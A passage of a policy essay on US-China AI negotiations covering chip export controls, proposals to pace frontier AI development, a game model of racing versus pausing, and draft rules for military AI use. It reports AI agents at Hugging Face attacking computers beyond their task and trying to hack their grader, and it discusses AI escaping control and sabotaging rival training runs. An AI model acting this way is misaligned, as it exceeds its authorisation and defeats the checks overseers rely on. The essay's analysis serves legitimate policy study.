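Defenders of the controls can reasonably justify restricting civilian buyers because the Commerce Department can't reliably tell which Chinese buyers work for the army. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately removes barriers between civilian and military research. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that this had weakened its older rules, which applied only when an exporter knew about a forbidden use. A limit on the total supply works without that knowledge and, unlike a pledge of human control, without trust in Beijing.

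But a limit on the total number of chips leaves Beijing to decide who gets them. If China has half as many as it wants, its government can give the PLA everything it asks for and let makers of shopping assistants go without. Military decision support needs so few chips that it would be among the last uses to suffer, and only extraordinarily tight controls would affect it.

Supporters of selling older chips to China argue that restricting sales helps American companies' competitors. In response to the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on to the Commerce Department a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American companies left. On this view, every H20 that Nvidia can't sell gives Huawei a customer, along with revenue and programmers who learn to write for its chips. Supporters also argue that if China stays on American chips that are a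 generation old, the United States keeps both its lead and the revenue from sales.

This argument is fairly convincing for the H20 and much less so for the H200. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, which is what Chinese developers lack for training. It is older only in the sense that Nvidia now sells something better. The strategy also works only if China accepts becoming dependent, and the small number of orders suggests that Beijing recognizes this aim and opposes it.

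The January and November rules are also hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, the cap would allow it to apply to send 100,000 to China. That is more than 130 times the number that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign data centre without a licence. If it is safe to send 100,000 H200s to China, there should be little reason to worry about a Chinese company renting 1,000 in Malaysia. One explanation is that different officials wrote the two policies. Commerce announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

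The dispute over older chips matters less to military use of AI than either side implies. Selling the H200 would help Chinese companies train better models, some of which the PLA would adopt, but Chinese command posts would keep using AI even if the US withheld the chip.

### Beijing's objection

The Chinese government says that Washington stretches national security to cover ordinary trade, and that the real aim is to hold back China's development. The American rules partly support this objection. The Commerce Department justified the January 2026 policy by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and wrote that its conditions were meant to keep the buyer's country from surpassing the United States in advanced computing. That goal is broader than keeping AI away from the PLA. The rules also apply the same licensing presumptions to a Chinese hospital that wants H100s to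 read scans as to other Chinese buyers.

American officials would reply that the two goals cannot be separated, because a country that leads in AI will also lead in military AI. This argument has some merit, but the exemption for recommendation software shows that the Commerce Department thinks it can separate some civilian uses from military ones. Beijing's complaint is also less sympathetic because its policy of military-civil fusion has made the two harder to separate.

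The Chinese objection most relevant to the talks is that the controls restrict only one side. The American military can buy every chip that Nvidia makes. One stated purpose of the controls is to slow China's military decision-making, and the Pentagon is speeding up its own, so Beijing will understandably see the policy as an attempt to win.

The Commerce Department called the 2022 control "unilateral". China did not agree to it and so has no commitment to break, and Washington can loosen or tighten it without Beijing's consent, as it did several times in 2025 and 2026. The controls become negotiable only if the United States is willing to trade them for something. Bessent, whose department directed the November rule, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he would be an obvious person to make such an offer. So far he has treated the United States staying ahead as a condition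 of the talks.

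## What is the case for negotiating the pace of AI development?

The case for negotiating a pace limit is that very capable AI could do great harm before any government uses it, so rules on state use would come too late. A pace limit would also bind both countries, whereas chip controls slow China and leave American companies free to go as fast as they like. The idea stopped being a fringe position in 2026. When the head of Anthropic proposed slowing down in September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Neither the American nor the Chinese government endorsed it.

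### What an agreement could limit

The number of operations used to train a model is the easiest thing to define. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, built its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, around three thresholds for this number. Inspectors would monitor training runs starting at 10^22 operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. States would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations. For models that predate the treaty, they would also ban more than 10^23 operations of post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. Developers have already published many of those models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but a large modification takes so much computing power that states could prevent it.

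These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times what the treaty would allow. The treaty is also far stricter than the American chip rules, which let a Chinese company rent roughly 750 H100s without a licence. That many chips could reach the banned level in a little over two weeks.

A narrower agreement could restrict only high-risk training runs, such as those that reward AI agents for breaking into computers. Most of the industry could continue as before, but the two governments would have to agree on which skills are dangerous, and each would want exceptions for its own hackers.

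Negotiators could also limit automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments for the next model. If the next model is better at this work, it can build its successor faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it's the main reason people who once dismissed a slowdown now want one.

The mildest option is to require that models be tested before companies release them. The US government has already delayed releases without a treaty. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But a rule on release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, including any it uses to build its next model.

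### Speed limits and sabotage

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks Washington to work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories argue that no such controls exist yet, and they aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Their employers face a similar problem to the US and Chinese governments, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

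Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of coordination with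 China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT missile agreements.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that AI companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If companies won't show everything to evaluators they picked themselves, they will be even less willing to show it to Chinese inspectors.

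In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with a ladder that has a full pause at the top. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would not apply if China paused too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply to any pause.

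*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats instead of an agreement. Each government would deter the other from a bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it, with cyberattacks on the training run or, if those failed, strikes on the data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

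Deterrence of this kind needs no signed agreement and little trust, but it could easily start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already warned that a government might attack its rival's data centres in the hope of keeping the war limited. Leaders would have to decide from intelligence reports, before the project finished, whether a data centre had become dangerous enough to attack.

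### Would a rule on state use have covered Hugging Face?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent example of a danger that arises before states use AI. OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. No government had ordered the attack, and no army or intelligence agency was using the agents. Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the program grading them.

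The pledge Bessent described in November would not have applied, because it concerns major military operations. A much broader rule, requiring a human to approve every cyberattack by a state, would not have applied either, because OpenAI is not a state.

Suppose the agents had belonged to the National Security Agency and the target had been Chinese. The broad rule would have forbidden the attack but not prevented it, because a rule on use governs only what officials may let AI do, and the agents at Hugging Face did things that nobody had let them do. Any promise of human control therefore depends on developers being able to build systems that people can control. This is the strongest argument for talking about development.

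A slower pace is not necessarily the right remedy. The breach happened during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release would have permitted it and might have led to more such tests. Better isolation of the test computers might have stopped it regardless of the pace of development. MIRI's cap would have prevented it only by keeping companies from training such capable models.

The case for negotiating pace rests more on what the next swarm could do than on July's, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his guess, and no experiment supports the date. But similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, so OpenAI's carelessness doesn't explain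 all of them. If the agents are improving faster than the methods for controlling them, slowing their development would help.

### When would both sides keep a pause?

An agreement will last only if neither side gains by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game between two states trying to build superintelligence. Here the word means AI far better than humans at almost everything, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

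Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down but, in the model, removes all risk. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control and ruins both countries. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 points, a safe loss is worth 0, and the two states are level. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected 50 points. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 67.9 percent when uncertainty about the technology is moderate.

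Everything then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Set its cost at 100 points, so that a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better. Racing while the other side pauses is worth

67.9% × (85% × 100 − 15% × 100) = 47.5

which is less than 50, so neither side gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps. If both race, each gets 27.5 points. A state that pauses while its rival races gets only 21.9, so it would rather race too. Other costs give other results:

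| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 35.0 | Both race |
| 100 | 50 | 47.5 | 21.9 | 27.5 | Depends on trust |
| 300 | 50 | 27.2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Both pause |

At a cost of 50, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At costs between about 76 and 216, a joint pause is stable and the states are in a trust dilemma, where each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will. Above about 216, each would pause even if the other raced.

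How confident a state must be that the other will pause depends heavily on the numbers assumed. At a cost of 100, it should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 70 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman, who also see a trust dilemma, give each side 10 points if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, 11 percent confidence is enough. They conclude that the means of checking an agreement could be "far from perfect", but this conclusion depends on payoffs they chose to illustrate the idea.

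Beliefs about the danger matter even more. If leaders put the risk from racing at 5 percent instead of 15, and racing still gives the same advantage in speed, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable rises from 76 to about 428. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely and have no past cases to learn from, so two governments could sincerely reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

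A lead makes the leading country more willing to keep a joint pause and its rival less willing. If the United States had a 73 percent chance of winning when both sides pause, racing alone would be worth at most 72.4 points to it and a joint pause 73.1, so it would keep the pause even if it thought a catastrophe would do no harm. China would have only 27 points to lose, and racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent. It would keep the pause only if it put the harm from a catastrophe above about 157 points, twice the threshold for two equal rivals.

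In this model, chip controls make Beijing less willing to pause because they widen the American lead. That counts against McGuire's plan to widen the lead first and negotiate later, and against Amodei's wish to combine coordination with tighter controls. But the model doesn't include bargaining, so Washington can't offer to loosen the controls in return for a pause. If China raced anyway, the controls would make it less likely to win. If the American lead were large enough to give the United States a 95 percent chance of winning under a joint pause, China would win only about 10 percent of the time by racing alone.

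The model also assumes that both sides are equally good at safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops a similar assumption and finds a "saviour premium", an extra reason to finish first if you think your own AI would be safer:

premium = cost of catastrophe × (chance that our AI is safe − chance that theirs is)

If American leaders think their AI would be safe 90 percent of the time and China's 70 percent, then winning has an extra value to them equal to a fifth of the harm a catastrophe would do. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more they want to win, so fear of AI can speed up a race as well as stop one. This extra value disappears if both sides really do hold back, because then neither wins.

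### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express. In the game, these remarks imply that the loser gets nothing. Trump has since spoken of "joint guardrails" with Xi, but neither he nor Bessent has publicly offered to slow American development.

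The sharpest Chinese response came from Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, whose editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China through technological barriers. An editorial is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than a ministry statement. This one mostly attacked the terms of Amodei's proposal, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American ones. The newspaper also wrote that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepted that the risk exists.

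Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" does not commit China to any particular pace. According to VOA, McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That would make it hard to persuade Beijing to accept a slowdown, even on fair terms.

### Objections to a slowdown

American critics mostly say that a slowdown would help China, as in Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the same point in 2025, citing an announcement by Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that also binds China, unless China would cheat undetected.

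Katzke and Futerman use an example to show what such an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. They would hold back only if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

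A Chinese critic has the opposite worry, that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. Amodei has given Beijing good reason to think so, since he argues that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whether it would do so depends on the type of limit:

- A cap above today's best models would let China catch up. American companies would reach the cap and wait, and Chinese companies would arrive some months later.
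- A cap below today's best models, like MIRI's, would preserve the American lead for as long as the companies could keep using what they had already trained, because China could not train equivalents.
- A speed limit would roughly preserve the gap if both sides moved at the same rate.

China should therefore prefer a high cap, while the United States should prefer a speed limit. These preferences conflict, but the two countries can bargain over them.

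Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem for any cap on computing power. Suppose better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given result to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. MIRI proposes adjusting the thresholds over time and restricting research on algorithms. Lowering a threshold is simple enough, but restricting research would mean policing what thousands of scientists study and publish, in two countries that don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms could make superintelligence harder to control by treaty.

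A speed limit on self-improvement would avoid that problem because it would apply to progress from any source. But nobody knows how to measure the speed. The New Indian Express points out that a satellite could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. He replies that paced progress would still seem fast. That answers the objection to a mild slowdown, but not to MIRI's cap, which would let companies keep using existing models while barring them from training better ones.

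The game leaves out the medicine and growth lost to delay, and including them changes the result. At a catastrophe cost of 100, a joint pause beats racing alone by only 2.5 points, so the pause would collapse if delay took 3 points from each side. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, does include what AI earns before the race ends. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, includes risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A pause might therefore be impossible to agree on today but possible in two years, when there might be less time to use it.

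### Who gains from the race story

Talk of a race with China has been useful to American AI companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that regulation would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a race for AI dominance.

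Calls to slow down can also benefit the company making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The critics also have ties to AI companies. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

The race may be real even if companies profit from saying so. Alibaba's plans suggest that at least one large Chinese company is aiming for superintelligence. The commercial motives are a better reason to doubt the claim that whoever comes second loses everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in the best model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. If the loser of the race between two equal rivals kept just 30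 of the 100 points, a joint pause would become stable at a catastrophe cost of about 23 instead of 76.

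## What would a rule on state use say, and what would it change?

Negotiators who can't agree on how fast to develop AI could still agree on how states use it, because a rule on use would leave both countries free to build whatever models they like. Its effect would depend almost entirely on its wording. A promise that no machine will decide to fire a nuclear missile would change very little, but one about who reads the evidence before a president is told that China is about to attack could change a good deal.

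### Five possible rules

The wording below is invented, and the rules run roughly from narrow to broad.

| Name | Draft wording | Stage of the decision cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rule | No AI system will decide to use nuclear weapons. | Choose |
| Warning rule | People will check any AI report of a nuclear attack against a source that the AI did not process. | Interpret |
| Operations rule | A human commander will approve every major military operation. | Choose |
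| Intelligence rule | An analyst will read the evidence behind any warning of an attack before a leader acts on it. | Interpret |
| Interference rule | Neither side will let AI break into or disrupt the other's nuclear command and control. | Act |

Biden and Xi agreed to something very close to the launch rule in Lima. The rule would change little today, since American commanders already say that AI must never make the launch decision, but it could still matter. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic before deciding to leave the last step to a few officers in a bunker. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could again be tempted to automate retaliation, and the launch rule would forbid that.

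The warning rule would extend an old American practice of confirming an attack with two different kinds of sensor by requiring that the same AI not interpret both. China is still building its early-warning system, so it could design in this separation from the start. The rule would make confirming an attack slower. Three minutes of checking is bearable when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but much less so when a submarine fires from nearby and the missile arrives in ten minutes.

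The operations rule resembles the pledge Bessent described in November. Its effect would depend on what counts as "major", and each government would presumably decide for itself whether, for example, a cyberattack on a port qualifies.

The intelligence rule would be much more intrusive because it would apply in peacetime as well as in a crisis. It could not ban AI from intelligence work, because no agency has enough people to read everything it collects, so it would cover only the last step before a leader acts. AI could still influence that step, because an analyst who reads the 40 messages that a program selected knows nothing about the 4,000 it discarded.

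The interference rule would protect the systems each side most needs to trust. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear communications can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, and an AI agent could enter those communications by accident from an ordinary military network. But the rule wouldn't stop human hackers from doing what it forbids AI to do. Banning all interference would make more sense, though that would be a rule about nuclear weapons, not AI. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an AI-only rule covers a human hacker who uses a model to find a way in.

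### What counts as human involvement?

Centrum.cz asked whether, under Bessent's pledge, approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. A looser arrangement could let the machine choose and attack its targets while a person watches and can stop it.

Specialists say a weapon has a human "in the loop" if it waits for a person's approval, and a human "on the loop" if a person supervises it. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, these two types correspond roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also has a category for autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

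Whether a rule requires approval for each strike or only for the whole operation makes a large difference in practice. If approving the operation is enough, one signature could cover all the 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. If each strike needs its own approval and an officer spends five minutes on it, that day's approvals would take about 83 hours of work, which four officers on duty at a time could handle. Even at the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 84 officers working at once would be enough. That would cancel much of the saving in staff, but a large army could supply that many officers.

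An officer who spends those five minutes looking only at the software's label, map and ranking can catch a target in the wrong country, but probably not a truck that the software mistook for a launcher. He needs the original images to catch that mistake, and some assurance that refusing to approve a target won't end his career.

The power to stop a machine is only as useful as the supervisor's attention. The PLA wants one system to control about 80 aircraft. A supervisor who looked at each one for three seconds would take four minutes to check them all, and a drone could act in that time without the supervisor noticing.

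Even close allies have not agreed on a standard for AI targeting. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three policy formulas among Australia's partners. It also offers five draft procedures for individual units, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

### What Washington requires of itself

The most detailed public rule in either country is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and, as Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out, it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

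It mostly creates a procedure. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The weapon must attack only within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request input from its operator. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack.

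The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore excludes an AI agent that breaks into a Chinese command network, and most likely a program that only ranks targets for a human. Of the five rules above, only the operations rule overlaps much with the directive, and the directive's key phrase there, "appropriate levels", is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had copied the phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer.

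Even this text may change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the text. By September the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement.

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that spells out what human judgment would involve. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Engineers can build to these requirements and inspectors can test them, which they can't do with "appropriate levels" of human judgment. But the office that would do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and Liang judged the bill's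 prospects uncertain. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This policy statement is not a ban. The Senate draft would add one by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, so under the draft AI could still help choose which cities or bases a president considers destroying.

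In Lima, Biden agreed with Xi on less than Washington had already promised. In 2022, Washington joined Britain and France in pledging human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning, which the Lima statement leaves out.

### What the two governments have signed and voted for

The table shows where Washington and Beijing stood on the main international texts. None of them is legally binding.

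| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
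| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Apparently for |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Political Declaration was the Biden administration's attempt to set norms for military AI before anyone else did. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Among other things, they agreed to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to train personnel against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. The United States dropped that commitment from the final text in November, so its main diplomatic document on military AI does not include even a rule on nuclear launch.

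The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña hosted summits on responsible military use of AI. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsements of the first summit's document, more than 60 of the second and 40 of the third. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only about a third of the countries attending the A Coruña summit had signed at the time, and that some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 but still did not include the United States or China.

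The United States voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, although the 2025 text mainly arranged for governments to meet and exchange views. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China is not on the list of states that opposed it or abstained.

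The vote on nuclear command the same day is more revealing. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", not only of the decision to launch. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they would maintain that control. The preamble cites the Lima statement approvingly, but the United States still voted no, as did Britain and France, whose own policy the preamble quotes.

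The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

These votes don't prove that the nuclear powers reject human control over warning and communications, because the resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement nuclear powers are reluctant to endorse. All nine nuclear-armed countries also boycotted the December 2026 conference where the 75 states in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

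China abstained in the 2023 United Nations committee vote on autonomous weapons and again in 2025. The United States voted yes in 2023 but had switched to no by the 2025 vote. Support elsewhere stayed high, with 163 states in favour in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

That majority has not produced a treaty. On 21 November 2026, the day after Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge, a UN weapons conference ended with a promise of more talks within two years. About 100 countries had backed regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

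The United States can consistently welcome a promise of human involvement and resist rules about it, because its objection in 2025 was to global governance, and a deal between two presidents creates none. Washington may well accept terms in an agreement with Beijing that it rejects in General Assembly texts. China's record suggests a different difficulty. Beijing rarely votes against these texts, but it abstains on the ones that would restrict its own weapons.

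### China's narrow definition

When China backed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons in its 2018 position paper at the United Nations, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill or maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
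- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Together, the items on the Chinese list describe a weapon that hardly any army would want. A drone that can pick out and kill a soldier without human approval, but has an off switch, would not be on the list because someone could stop it. The Pentagon would still call it an autonomous weapon, because it can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. China drew a similar line in a 2022 paper that separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time.

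Retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, took part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. He said it took the Americans "a while to understand" that the Chinese saw autonomous weapons differently (Gu, 2024, *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*). Two governments could sincerely sign a ban on autonomous weapons and mean different things by it. That is a good reason to write rules about specific decisions, such as approving a strike or confirming a warning.

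The definition is convenient for China, but American texts also have convenient gaps, and Chinese wording has sometimes prevailed. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Beijing asked major powers to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" and not to seek absolute military advantage. The White House's account of the Lima meeting repeated the first part of that request but not the second.

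### Thirty minutes in the Taiwan Strait

In a hypothetical crisis, China is holding a large exercise around Taiwan, and an American carrier group is sailing east of the island. Twelve Chinese mobile launchers leave their base at night. Their missiles, like some real Chinese missiles, can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. American software estimates that the launchers will be ready to fire at 02:30. American missiles would take twelve minutes to reach them, so the president would have to order a strike by 02:18 to hit them first.

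| Time | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | American software labels the launchers as preparing to fire | None applies |
| 02:04 | A language model combines the label with 40 intercepted messages in a one-page warning. An analyst reads the page, not the messages, and sends it on for planning | Intelligence rule broken |
| 02:08 | A planning program ranks four options: destroy the launchers, disrupt their communications, move the ships, call Beijing | None applies |
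| 02:10 | The program drafts orders for the strike. An AI agent breaks into the launchers' network, which also carries orders to nuclear units | Interference rule broken |
| 02:15 | An admiral presents the plan to the president | Operations rule applies |
| 02:18 | The president approves it, and the missiles take off | Operations rule kept |
| 02:20 | Chinese software reports a nuclear attack, arriving at 02:30, and officers pass the report on unchecked | Warning rule broken |
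| 02:24 | Chinese leaders decide whether to fire nuclear missiles | Launch rule kept, whatever they decide |

The launchers were taking part in a drill. Several of the 40 messages mentioned it, but the model left it out of the summary.

Two human approvals in this story were formalities. The analyst approved a summary she couldn't judge because she didn't have the messages. The president had real authority, but he had only three minutes to decide, based on a page of text and a list with the strike at the top. His approval would still fully satisfy Bessent's version of the pledge.

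Requiring him to approve each strike would not have helped. He would have had fifteen seconds for each launcher, and the mistake applied to all twelve. The power to stop the attack might have helped more, if the missiles could change course in flight. Someone would have had until 02:30 to find the messages about the drill, but by then China would already have seen the missiles coming.

The intelligence rule would have applied early enough to matter. If reading the messages took ten minutes, the analyst would have finished at 02:14 and noticed the drill, and the warning would never have become a strike plan. The warning rule could have helped later, on the Chinese side. An officer who checked the software's report against separate radar data might have asked, as Petrov did in 1983, why a nuclear war would begin with so few missiles. The launch rule would have made no difference, because people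 would have made the final decision anyway.

An invented case can make almost any rule look good, so the opposite case matters too. If the launchers had been about to attack, ten minutes of reading would have delayed the president's briefing from 02:15 to 02:25, too late to strike first, and the ships might have been hit first. This risk is the real drawback of the intelligence rule, and an admiral with 5,000 sailors aboard a carrier would have good reason to object.

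A better draft could let an unchecked warning go to the fleet at 02:04, so that the ships could turn away and prepare their defences, but forbid any attack based on it until an analyst had read the evidence. This would reduce the rule's disadvantage, though the fleet would still lose the chance to fire first. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often such warnings are false, and no government publishes that figure.

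None of the five rules covers the ranking at 02:08, although putting "call Beijing" last probably influenced everyone who saw the list. Negotiators could require programs to present options without ranking them, but staffs would probably find a way around that quickly, since ranking options is much of the reason they want the software.

### The case for use rules

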